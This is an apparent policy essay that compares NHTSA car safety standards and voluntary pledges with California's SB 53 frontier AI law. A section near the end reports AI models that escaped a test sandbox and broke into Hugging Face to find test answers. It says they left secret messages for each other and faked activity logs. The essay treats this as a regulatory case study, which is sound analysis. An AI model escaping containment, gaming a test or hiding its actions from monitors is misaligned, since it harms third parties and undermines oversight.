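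The braking pledge gave NHTSA a reason to put off a mandate, since carmakers were adding the equipment anyway, but the pledge may not explain the delay by itself. The technology was less mature in 2016, and a rule written then would probably have set low requirements because the agency would have had trouble showing that carmakers could meet high ones. NHTSA cited the improvement since the pledge as a reason for acting when it did.

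The pledge does not seem to have slowed the spread of basic systems. NHTSA took 11 months to finish Standard 127 after proposing it, and gave carmakers just over five years to comply. On the same timetable, a rule proposed in March 2016 would have had a compliance deadline in about September 2022. By then, because of the pledge, carmakers had put automatic braking in about 90% of new vehicles. The pledge also made the later standard cheaper, because most vehicles already had the sensors and, in NHTSA's view, needed only better software.

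NHTSA defends its decision to regulate by noting that only about 70% of vehicles had stability control or cameras while its consumer ratings recommended them. This argument is weak because adoption of both features was still rising quickly at the time, so 70% was not the limit, and automatic braking reached 90% without a mandate. The agency's stronger arguments are that the pledge covered only low speeds and that market pressure to protect pedestrians may be weak.

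The pledge did much less to make the systems better. IIHS made its ratings harder several times over the decade, but in 2026 the pledge still required only the level of braking that carmakers had agreed to in 2016. A rule in 2016 might have started with easy tests and made them harder on a fixed schedule, just as the stability control standard raised the share of vehicles that had to comply. The pledge could have done the same. Companies can fully keep an undemanding promise, so when AI developers report that they have honored theirs, that doesn't show the promises were demanding.

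## How much US car standards added to what makers did voluntarily

Two assessments of NHTSA's standards as a whole differ widely. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency's recent rules added little to what carmakers were doing anyway. NHTSA's own analysts credit its standards with 63% of the net benefits of half a century of safety equipment. Much of the difference comes from what each side assumes carmakers would have done later without the standards.

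### The eight major rules of 2003 to 2013

The White House budget office counted eight NHTSA safety rules from this period as major. They included the stability control, side impact and truck stopping distance rules. The other five covered tire pressure warnings, ejection through side windows, head restraints, roof strength, and lap-and-shoulder belts for the middle rear seat. The camera rule came too late to be included.

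Together, the eight rules had estimated benefits of $11.2 billion to $19.1 billion a year and costs of $3.7 billion to $7.3 billion. The budget office took these figures from NHTSA without further analysis. Five of the rules account for more than 90% of the benefits.

| Rule | Benefits per year | Costs per year | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | $6.0–11.3 billion | $0.9 billion | Planned for 71% of 2011 vehicles |
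| Ejection through side windows | $1.5–2.4 billion | $0.4–1.4 billion | Combination side airbags expected in 55% of 2011 vehicles |
| Truck stopping distances | $1.3–1.5 billion | $0.02–0.16 billion | Better brakes on sale |
| Tire pressure warnings | $1.0–1.3 billion | $0.9–2.3 billion | Anti-lock brakes, which the cheaper system needed, in 67% of vehicles |
| Side impact | $0.7–1.1 billion | $0.4–1.1 billion | Head protection promised for all vehicles by 2009 |

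Mashaw and Harfst argue that all eight rules largely codified technology that carmakers had already adopted, were adopting, had promised or could easily build. Without the rules, they write, American vehicle safety "might have looked almost the same." Congress sometimes codified existing practice even more closely, as when it required an interlock between the brake and the gear shift that 80% of cars already had. Carmakers had already agreed with NHTSA to fit it, and about 98% of cars were due to have it before the requirement took effect.

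The ejection rule is a weaker example of a mandate that codified technology already in use. Side curtain airbags were common, and carmakers could comply by making them larger, keeping them inflated longer and tethering them more tightly. NHTSA lowered the speed of one test to suit existing designs and gave the industry until September 2017 to comply. But the curtains also had to deploy when a vehicle rolled over. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a study for NHTSA, reports that curtains of that kind were still fairly rare on 2012 passenger cars.

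Mashaw and Harfst's main evidence is that, in almost every case, half of new vehicles had the technology before the standard took effect. This comparison covers only four of the eight rules; for the others, NHTSA either had not yet measured the effect on deaths or had found none. Stability control is a partial exception among the four, because passenger cars reached 50% only in 2010, a year after the phase-in began.

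A technology that reaches 50% of cars also won't necessarily spread to the rest, as happened when adoption of anti-lock brakes stalled. The thesis is convincing about where NHTSA got its ideas, but it also has to assume how far each technology would have spread without a standard.

### The tire pressure rule

The tire pressure rule is the only one of the eight that anyone challenged in court. Congress had ordered the rule during the controversy over a recall of Firestone tires, and the court made it stricter by removing the cheaper way to comply.

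Instead of measuring the pressure inside each tire, as a direct system does, the cheaper indirect system uses the wheel-speed sensors of the anti-lock brakes. A soft tire has a slightly smaller radius, so it turns faster than the others. If all four tires lose air at the same rate, the indirect system has nothing to compare. NHTSA's estimates for the two systems were:

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
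| Cost per vehicle | $66 | $13, if it has anti-lock brakes |
| Cases of low pressure detected | All | About half |
| Lives saved per year | 124 | 79 |
| Injuries made less severe per year | 8,722 | 5,176 |

The budget office favored the indirect system partly because it hoped carmakers would install more anti-lock brakes to use it. NHTSA replied that no manufacturer would spend $240 on anti-lock brakes to save $53 on tire sensors. The agency also had no reliable evidence that anti-lock brakes reduced deaths in cars and light trucks. Under the 2002 compromise, a carmaker that chose the indirect system had to warn buyers in the owner's manual that it might miss half of all cases.

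A federal appeals court struck down this option in 2003. It pointed out that the law called for a warning when "a tire" was low, and a system that missed half of the cases did not provide one. The court added that NHTSA had to weigh costs against benefits and could not simply pick the cheapest option.

NHTSA could not drop the rule, because Congress had ordered it. For the same reason, carmakers had little chance of overturning the stricter version, although the justification for it was fairly weak. NHTSA relied on a single Indiana University study to estimate how often low tire pressure causes crashes, and its highest cost estimate was well above its highest benefit estimate. Public Citizen and the tire industry challenged the 2005 version, which gave the system 20 minutes to warn drivers and did not cover replacement tires. Another court dismissed their case because they could not show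 that the rule harmed them.

The court's 2003 decision saved at most 45 more lives a year, the difference between the two columns. NHTSA had already planned to reconsider the indirect option in 2005 and expected to end it.

### Whether cars or everything else made driving safer

Mashaw and Harfst also argue that most of the improvement in road safety had other causes. In 1966, 4.57 occupants of cars and light trucks died for every 100 million miles driven. By 2012, the figure was 0.82. Kahane estimates that without any of the safety technologies he studied, the rate would have been 4.61 in 1966 and about 1.86 in 2012. The share of the fall that would have happened anyway is therefore:

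(4.61 − 1.86) / (4.57 − 0.82) = 73%

The other causes include safer roads, less drunk driving, better trauma care and a smaller share of young drivers. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that nearly three-quarters of the reduction in risk did not depend on NHTSA's standards.

But the result depends on which improvement comes first in the calculation. Kahane estimated that the risk of death in the average vehicle on the road in 2012 was 56% lower than in one from 1960, given the same driver, roads and medical care. If only vehicles had improved, the 2012 rate would have been about 4.61 × 0.44 = 2.03. Vehicle improvements alone would then have accounted for 68% of the fall. The two shares add up to more than 100% because each improvement leaves fewer deaths for the other to prevent.

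Kahane avoids this problem by multiplying the two effects. From 1960 to 2012, vehicle technology cut the risk by 56% and other factors cut it by 57%. Most of the reduction from other factors came before 1983. From then on, they cut the risk by only about 16%, while vehicle technology cut it by about half, although the vehicle figure includes the large increase in seat belt use.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the standards, because carmakers adopted some of the technology voluntarily. Kahane tries to separate the two, and links 547,938 (89%) of the 613,501 lives that safety technology saved from 1960 to 2012 to standards in effect. But he attributes every life saved by equipment installed after its standard took effect to that standard. If a company had already fitted a device to all its cars for ten years, he would still attribute the lives it saved in cars built after that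 to the new standard. As the older cars wore out, he would attribute fewer lives, and eventually none, to the company's voluntary choice. Mashaw and Harfst are right to reject this as a measure of what the standards added.

### NHTSA's split between voluntary and attributable benefits

NHTSA published a more careful division between voluntary and required safety equipment in December 2024. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) covers equipment linked to the federal motor vehicle safety standards (FMVSS) on cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019. It excludes equipment that was already standard on every 1965 model.

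| 1968–2019, in 2019 dollars | Voluntary | Attributable to standards | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | $464 billion | $586 billion | 56% |
| Benefits | $6.4 trillion | $10.9 trillion | 63% |
| Net benefits | $6.0 trillion | $10.3 trillion | 63% |

Most of the benefits come from the value people place on avoiding death and disability. If the analysis includes only economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, total benefits fall from $17.3 trillion to $3.7 trillion, but the standards still account for 63% of the net benefits.

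Cost estimates come mainly from engineers who take vehicles apart and price the parts. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, estimates that equipment linked to the standards added $2,428 (about 9% of the car's cost) and 239 pounds to the average 2019 car.

To divide the totals, Simons and colleagues use as their baseline the model year in production on the September 1 before NHTSA proposed a standard. They count the share of vehicles that already complied in that year as voluntary, hold that share fixed for later years, and attribute everything above it to the standard. In their example, 30% of cars comply in the baseline year of 2001, 50% in 2002 and all of them from 2003 on.

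The last two columns below test the assumption by letting the voluntary share rise by 5 or 10 percentage points a year instead.

| Model year | Cars that comply | Voluntary, frozen | Attributable, frozen | Attributable if voluntary share rises 5 points a year | Attributable if it rises 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2002 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
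| 2003 | 100% | 30% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 2008 | 100% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 0 |
| 2015 | 100% | 30% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Total for 2002–2019, in years of sales | | | 12.1 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

If the share of cars equipped voluntarily had risen by just 5 percentage points a year, the standard would have added a third as many equipped cars by 2019 as estimated by the official method, and about an eighth as many if the share had risen by 10 points a year.

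The early baseline also makes a large difference. NHTSA proposed the stability control rule in September 2006, which makes 2007 the baseline year. Carmakers planned to put the system in 42% of their vehicles that year, so under this method, installing it in the other 58% of every later year's vehicles would count as the rule's effect. NHTSA claimed only 29% when it issued the rule. The gap is wider for backup cameras. About 20% of new vehicles had one when NHTSA proposed that rule in December 2010, so installing them in roughly 80% of later vehicles would count as the rule's effect, compared with the 27% NHTSA claimed in 2014.

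Simons and colleagues chose such an early date because some carmakers start to comply once NHTSA proposes a rule. But they also end up crediting the standard with every later sale to a buyer who simply wanted a camera.

Other errors understate what the standards added. The authors generally treat early voluntary equipment as if it met the eventual standard, though they acknowledge that some of it may not have. Most early cameras, for example, failed at least one of the final requirements. The method also counts equipment as voluntary if carmakers installed it before the proposal because they expected a rule.

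If only a third of the net benefits credited to the standards depended on them, the standards' share of the total would fall from 63% to 21%, or about $3.4 trillion. If only an eighth did, their share would be 8%, or $1.3 trillion. The costs would shrink along with the benefits, so the standards would still return roughly $19 for every dollar spent. The assumption about later adoption therefore affects how much credit NHTSA deserves far more than it affects whether the standards were worth having.

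The history of side door beams in light trucks suggests that voluntary adoption doesn't always continue. Carmakers put steel beams in the side doors of passenger cars between 1969 and 1973, the year a standard for cars took effect. Light trucks mostly got the beams in 1994, according to Kahane. For about twenty years, the industry knew how to build the beams and left them out of most trucks. The beams may have been less useful in a taller vehicle, and buyers cared less about safety then than they do now. Still, a frozen baseline, which assumes no further voluntary adoption, would have been nearly accurate for these trucks.

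### The first federal standards

NHTSA was already following the industry before its defeats in court. The 1966 law required regulators to issue the first standards by January 31, 1967, and to base them on existing safety standards. Those existing standards came largely from the Society of Automotive Engineers and from the General Services Administration, which set safety requirements for cars the federal government bought.

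By Mashaw and Harfst's count, a 2004 NHTSA study linked 18 life-saving technologies on passenger cars to the agency's standards. Carmakers had introduced all 18 before the relevant standard, and 14 were in at least half of new cars by the time the standard took effect. The first set of standards covered nine of those 14.

In 1968, the average new car had $352 worth of equipment linked to the standards, in 2019 dollars, and Simons and colleagues classify 73% of that cost as voluntary. That share understates how much the standards codified existing practice, because it leaves out equipment that every 1965 car already had. By 2019, the voluntary share had fallen to 34%.

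These early standards deliberately codified technology already in use, yet the technologies they covered still save more lives than most later ones. The table gives Kahane's estimates for some of the most important.

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 | Lives saved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 | 15,485 |
| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 79,989 | 2,407 |
| Frontal airbags | 42,856 | 2,930 |
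| Stronger door locks and hinges | 42,135 | 1,127 |
| Stability control | 6,169 | 1,362 |
| All technologies studied | 613,501 | 27,621 |

The first standards covered belts, steering columns and door locks, although carmakers and NHTSA improved the belts later. Their totals are large partly because they have built up over decades. Only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had stability control in 2012, so its annual figure will grow.

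Seat belts also saved more lives because states began requiring people to wear them. As these laws took effect, the lives saved by all vehicle technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, though most of the belts were already in the cars. Some states had required belts in new cars well before 1968, so the first federal belt standard also partly codified state law.

Kahane's way of dividing the credit also favors older equipment. He imagines 1,000 drivers dying in frontal crashes in cars with rigid steering columns, no airbags and nobody belted. Energy-absorbing columns, which cushion the driver's impact, cut deaths by 12.1%. Belts then cut the remainder by 42%, and airbags cut what is left by 25.3%:

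1,000 → 879 → 510 → 381

The column is credited with saving 121 lives because it is counted first. If it were counted last, it would reduce deaths from about 433 to 381 and be credited with only 52. The total of 619 lives saved is the same in either order.

All this shows that the first standards covered very good technologies, but it is weak evidence that the standards themselves saved those lives. Some 1967 cars already had energy-absorbing columns, and carmakers were very unlikely to have kept building rigid ones for another 45 years. The standards may have mattered most for the cheapest models and for the few years before the slowest companies would have adopted the technologies on their own.

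### How many years a mandate gains

A rule for new cars takes a long time to change the cars on the road. The average American car or light truck was 8.4 years old in 1995 and 11.4 years old in 2014. In 2015 the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, estimated that federal mandates could speed up the spread of several crash avoidance features through all registered vehicles "by as much as six years," according to Mashaw and Harfst.

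A year earlier, its sister organization, IIHS, had given a much larger figure for one feature. It told NHTSA that with a mandate for forward collision warnings, 95% of vehicles on the road could have had them 15 years sooner. Mashaw and Harfst could not explain the difference and called for more research.

A gain measured at 95% also exaggerates the benefit, because the first buyers get the feature at the same time with or without a rule. If a mandate brings the feature no sooner to them but six years sooner to the last owners, with a steady increase in between, the average gain is about three years. For a feature that saves 1,000 lives a year once every vehicle has it, the mandate would then save about 3,000 lives in total, rather than 6,000.

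### The case for earlier rules

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that NHTSA's recent rules achieved much, but they want the agency to issue rules sooner. They argue that it need not wait until half of vehicles have a technology, or limit itself to requirements that most existing devices already meet.

A simple calculation shows how much timing matters. Suppose that voluntary adoption follows an S-shaped curve that would eventually reach 100%, and that a rule suddenly requires the device on every new vehicle when the voluntary share is p. The number of vehicles that get the device only because of the rule, measured in years of sales, is:

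vehicles added = −ln(p) / r

Here r is the speed of uptake, which was about 0.36 a year for stability control.

| Voluntary share when the rule takes full effect | Vehicles added, in years of sales |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 6.4 |

A rule that takes full effect at 25% adoption adds nearly five times as many equipped vehicles as one that does so at 75%, regardless of how fast adoption grows. Both rules add more if adoption would otherwise have stalled short of 100%.

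Mashaw and Harfst also point out that the market for safety did not arise by itself. Carmakers seldom advertised safety before 1966. Half a century later, some crash avoidance features were spreading to only another 2% to 5% of vehicles on the road each year, even though by some estimates the features already on sale could save as many as 10,000 lives annually. Carmakers were asking for credits toward their fuel economy and emissions obligations for installing such features. Mashaw and Harfst argue that the companies would not have needed the credits if customer demand had been strong enough. Some devices, such as one that disables a driver's phone while the car is moving, may never sell well.

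Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, gave the opposite view to a Senate subcommittee in 2016. He said rules like those for stability control and cameras had taken six to ten years, by which time newer technology would have made them irrelevant. Voluntary agreements, he said, could be three or four years faster. The automatic braking pledge supports his claim about speed, but it did little to improve the systems' quality.

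Lawmakers also risk requiring a technology before anyone knows its faults. In 1991 Congress ordered airbags for front passengers as well as drivers. The bags inflated with enough force to kill a small child sitting too close. By 2000, NHTSA had linked airbags to the deaths of 158 people, including 92 children. One senior congressman blamed the government for forcing a new technology too early.

But carmakers had already planned to put airbags on both sides of 90% of their passenger vehicles by 1995. The industry also knew about the danger to children, and the standard allowed but did not require safer designs. So waiting for carmakers to commit to the technology did not prevent the deaths. Regulators need evidence from vehicles in use, even when carmakers have ambitious production plans.

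Regulators can have that evidence long before half of new vehicles have a device. NHTSA's strong crash data on stability control came from years when no more than 16% of new vehicles had it. The agency had almost no such data on cameras, partly because backover crashes are rare. An early rule is easiest to justify when the accidents it addresses are common enough for a few years of limited use to show whether the device works.

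## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

In September 2025, California became the first US state to pass a safety law for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Lawmakers took most of its content from what the leading companies already did, much as NHTSA had done with stability control. But NHTSA wrote one driving test that every car had to pass, while SB 53 has each developer write its own safety framework and lets the state fine developers that don't follow theirs.

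### Who the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

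Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

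### What each duty added

| Duty | Practice in September 2025 | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common among the leaders, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI | Fines for not following it |
| Publish a report with each new model | Common among the same companies, but critics faulted xAI for publishing too little | A deadline: no later than the model's release |
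| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No state reporting system | 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Rare | A report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Protect whistleblowers | State law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct | Protection for reporting catastrophic dangers, even legal ones |
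| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | General laws against deceptive business practices | A specific ban, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

The framework, the law's central requirement, must cover ten topics listed in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. These include how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, responds to that danger, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

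SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum, so a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. Existing stability control systems mostly passed NHTSA's test because they worked well, but nearly any framework that addresses all ten topics can satisfy SB 53, whether or not its policies work well.

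Frameworks were also common before the law took effect. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that twelve companies had one by early 2026. That is more than Brookings expected the law to cover.

The law requires a report on each new model and accepts the "system cards" that leading developers already published. Large developers have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The requirement probably had the most room to improve public reporting at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) notes that xAI had drawn criticism for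 opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting after its chatbot Grok produced antisemitic content.

The requirement to summarize assessments of internal use went furthest beyond existing practice. Companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and those models may run with fewer safeguards. Even in early 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that only Anthropic had committed to structured public reports that covered such models and explained its decisions to go ahead. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, and a developer has to summarize only the assessments it makes, which gives it some reason to make fewer.

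The whistleblower protections in SB 53 were a response to a real abuse. In May 2024, OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop an employee from reporting a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. However, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something alarming while working on an ordinary product may not qualify. Late amendments narrowed the group, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

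In a discussion of the essay *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk, since silence is always safe. The author replied that the law also requires companies to publish their frameworks and risk assessments, so they cannot stay silent altogether. They can still say less in interviews and blog posts.

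The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Only the state's attorney general can sue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the fines only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but that section sets no penalty if it doesn't.

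### The costlier duties that lawmakers dropped

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had gotten a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. That bill would have required developers to adopt safety and security procedures before training a covered model, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut the model down completely. It also included liability for catastrophic harm.

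OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill addressed "hypothetical" concerns, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked academics and other experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report.

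SB 53 kept shrinking on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents:

- They removed yearly outside audits, which would have started in 2030.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.
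- They limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.
- They made assessments of internal use confidential instead of public.
- They took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer.

Almost all of these changes brought the bill closer to what the leading companies were already doing. The audits would have been the most important addition, because they would have checked whether each developer followed its own framework. ARI points out that without them, the state depends on news reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

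The weaker bill won over some of SB 1047's critics. Tran names the investor Martin Casado and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, among those who praised SB 53 as more balanced. Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against it, even though OpenAI and Google already published frameworks and system cards. Carmakers, by contrast, had mostly stopped fighting rules that required little more than they were already doing.

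Part of the difference is that NHTSA writes one standard for the whole country, while AI companies feared that each state would write its own. Industry groups warned of duplicate reporting and slower innovation, and OpenAI told Newsom that early-stage companies often could not afford to comply. The complaint about compliance costs is weak against SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. The complaint about duplication is stronger, although the law lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own.

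### Why a developer might want the law

Anthropic (2025) said that SB 53 would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. It supported the bill because it expected these practices to weaken as more powerful models and growing competition gave companies stronger reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. A law would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by doing so.

Anthropic's argument assumes that voluntary disclosure would have fallen without the law, whereas the dispute over stability control was whether voluntary adoption would have stalled or kept rising. If that assumption is right, a law that changes nothing on its first day could have a large effect a few years later. An analyst who used 2025 practice as the baseline for later years would miss all of that effect.

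Brookings and Tran agree that the law mostly codifies what major companies do or claim to do, but they expect it to level the playing field by reaching companies that lag behind. That was usually the main benefit of codifying rules for cars. The benefit is smaller here because a poor framework is enough to comply with the law, whereas a carmaker that had left out stability control had to install a system that worked.

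ARI thinks disclosure alone is too little. Its sharpest criticism is that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a system people are already using. ARI also wants minimum standards, emergency powers, a way to verify compliance, and an agency that can update the rules. It would accept SB 53 as a first step but not as the model for a national law.

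The law's defenders can reply that nobody yet knows the right standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Regulators risk locking in bad policies if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. NHTSA's truck brake standard failed for lack of such evidence. But a law meant to collect evidence should be judged by how much it collects, and SB 53 collected little in the summer of 2026.

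### The hack that California did not have to hear about

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

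Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before anyone outside OpenAI knew where it had come from. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told lawmakers on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury or a realized catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if all of these conditions hold:

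1. The model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior.
3. The way it happens demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition arguably applied, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure of the first, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had hidden what they were doing. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated and found that the models had. OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 700 of them joined the attack.

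That makes the case for reporting stronger than it looked when the state official testified. The third condition is still the hardest to meet, because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The condition also gets the order wrong, as Arnold and Llerena argue, because a report is supposed to help the state work out whether a risk has grown, but the developer owes one only after reaching that conclusion itself.

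The state would have learned little even from a reportable incident, because a report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The METR and Redwood investigation went much deeper, but OpenAI set its limits. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits. An audit might not have prevented the hack, but an auditor with a legal mandate would have had a better chance of seeing the warnings in May.

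Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations, and SB 53 did not require reports of those incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack.

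OpenAI then asked California to toughen the law it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to have to monitor models during training and testing for things like break-ins, and to meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that has just paid for a safeguard has an obvious interest in making its competitors pay for it too. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, called the possible result a "moat" around established firms but added that the protections may be needed anyway. Unlike most of SB 53, this proposal would require something expensive that many developers may not yet do.

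### The first alleged violation

The hack showed how little the law asks developers to report. An earlier dispute tested whether it can hold them to their frameworks.

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

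OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test of this ability and relied on approximate ones. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

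The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If it sued, a court would have to interpret a sentence OpenAI wrote and apply it to an ability that OpenAI says it cannot measure properly. US car safety standards must use objective terms partly to avoid disputes like this, and in 1972 a court sent NHTSA's airbag rule back because the agency had not specified the test dummy objectively enough. SB 53 does not require developers to write their frameworks in objective terms. Because it is harder to catch a developer breaking a vague promise than a precise one, the law may discourage developers from making precise promises.

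Still, because of SB 53, the Midas Project can now ask the state to seek a fine against OpenAI, whereas before 2026 it could only have accused the company of breaking its word.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

A developer can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it, which SB 53 allows at any time. The developer has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, that would let it change the framework, release a model under the new version and tell the public a few weeks later.

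Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the industry's first safety framework, had committed the company to stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some safeguards planned for future models might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and the research organization RAND had described a level of security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

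The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved protection against theft by hostile governments into the second group. In return, it promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. It kept the safeguards already in place.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and noted that a footnote in the old policy already let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without similar ones. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in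 exchange.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Some of those changes may predate SB 53. But a rule that codifies existing practice is supposed to prevent such backsliding, and there was much better evidence of it here than NHTSA had for backup cameras.

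SB 53 could not have stopped Anthropic from deleting its pause commitment, which was in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Even if the commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have deleted it as long as it published the change and a justification.

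When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That careful wording allowed for abandoning them openly, and two months later Anthropic did so with one commitment, publishing a long explanation. SB 53 had little to do with this openness, since Anthropic was already publishing new versions of its policy, with the changes marked, before the law existed. It issued three more versions by the end of May.

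### Why a larger fine would not help much

A company whose safety promise has become expensive can keep the promise, rewrite it or break it. Suppose that keeping it would cost C, rewriting it would cost R in lost trust, and breaking it would cost B in expected fines and lost trust. A company that cares only about money will choose the cheapest of the three:

cost to the company = min(C, R, B)

SB 53 raises B, but it raises R only for companies that would otherwise have changed their frameworks without telling anyone. If a safeguard would cost a company $200 million by delaying a product, and rewriting the framework would cost it $50 million in lost business, the company will rewrite the framework. Increasing the maximum fine from $1 million to $1 billion would not change that, because the company would never pay the fine.

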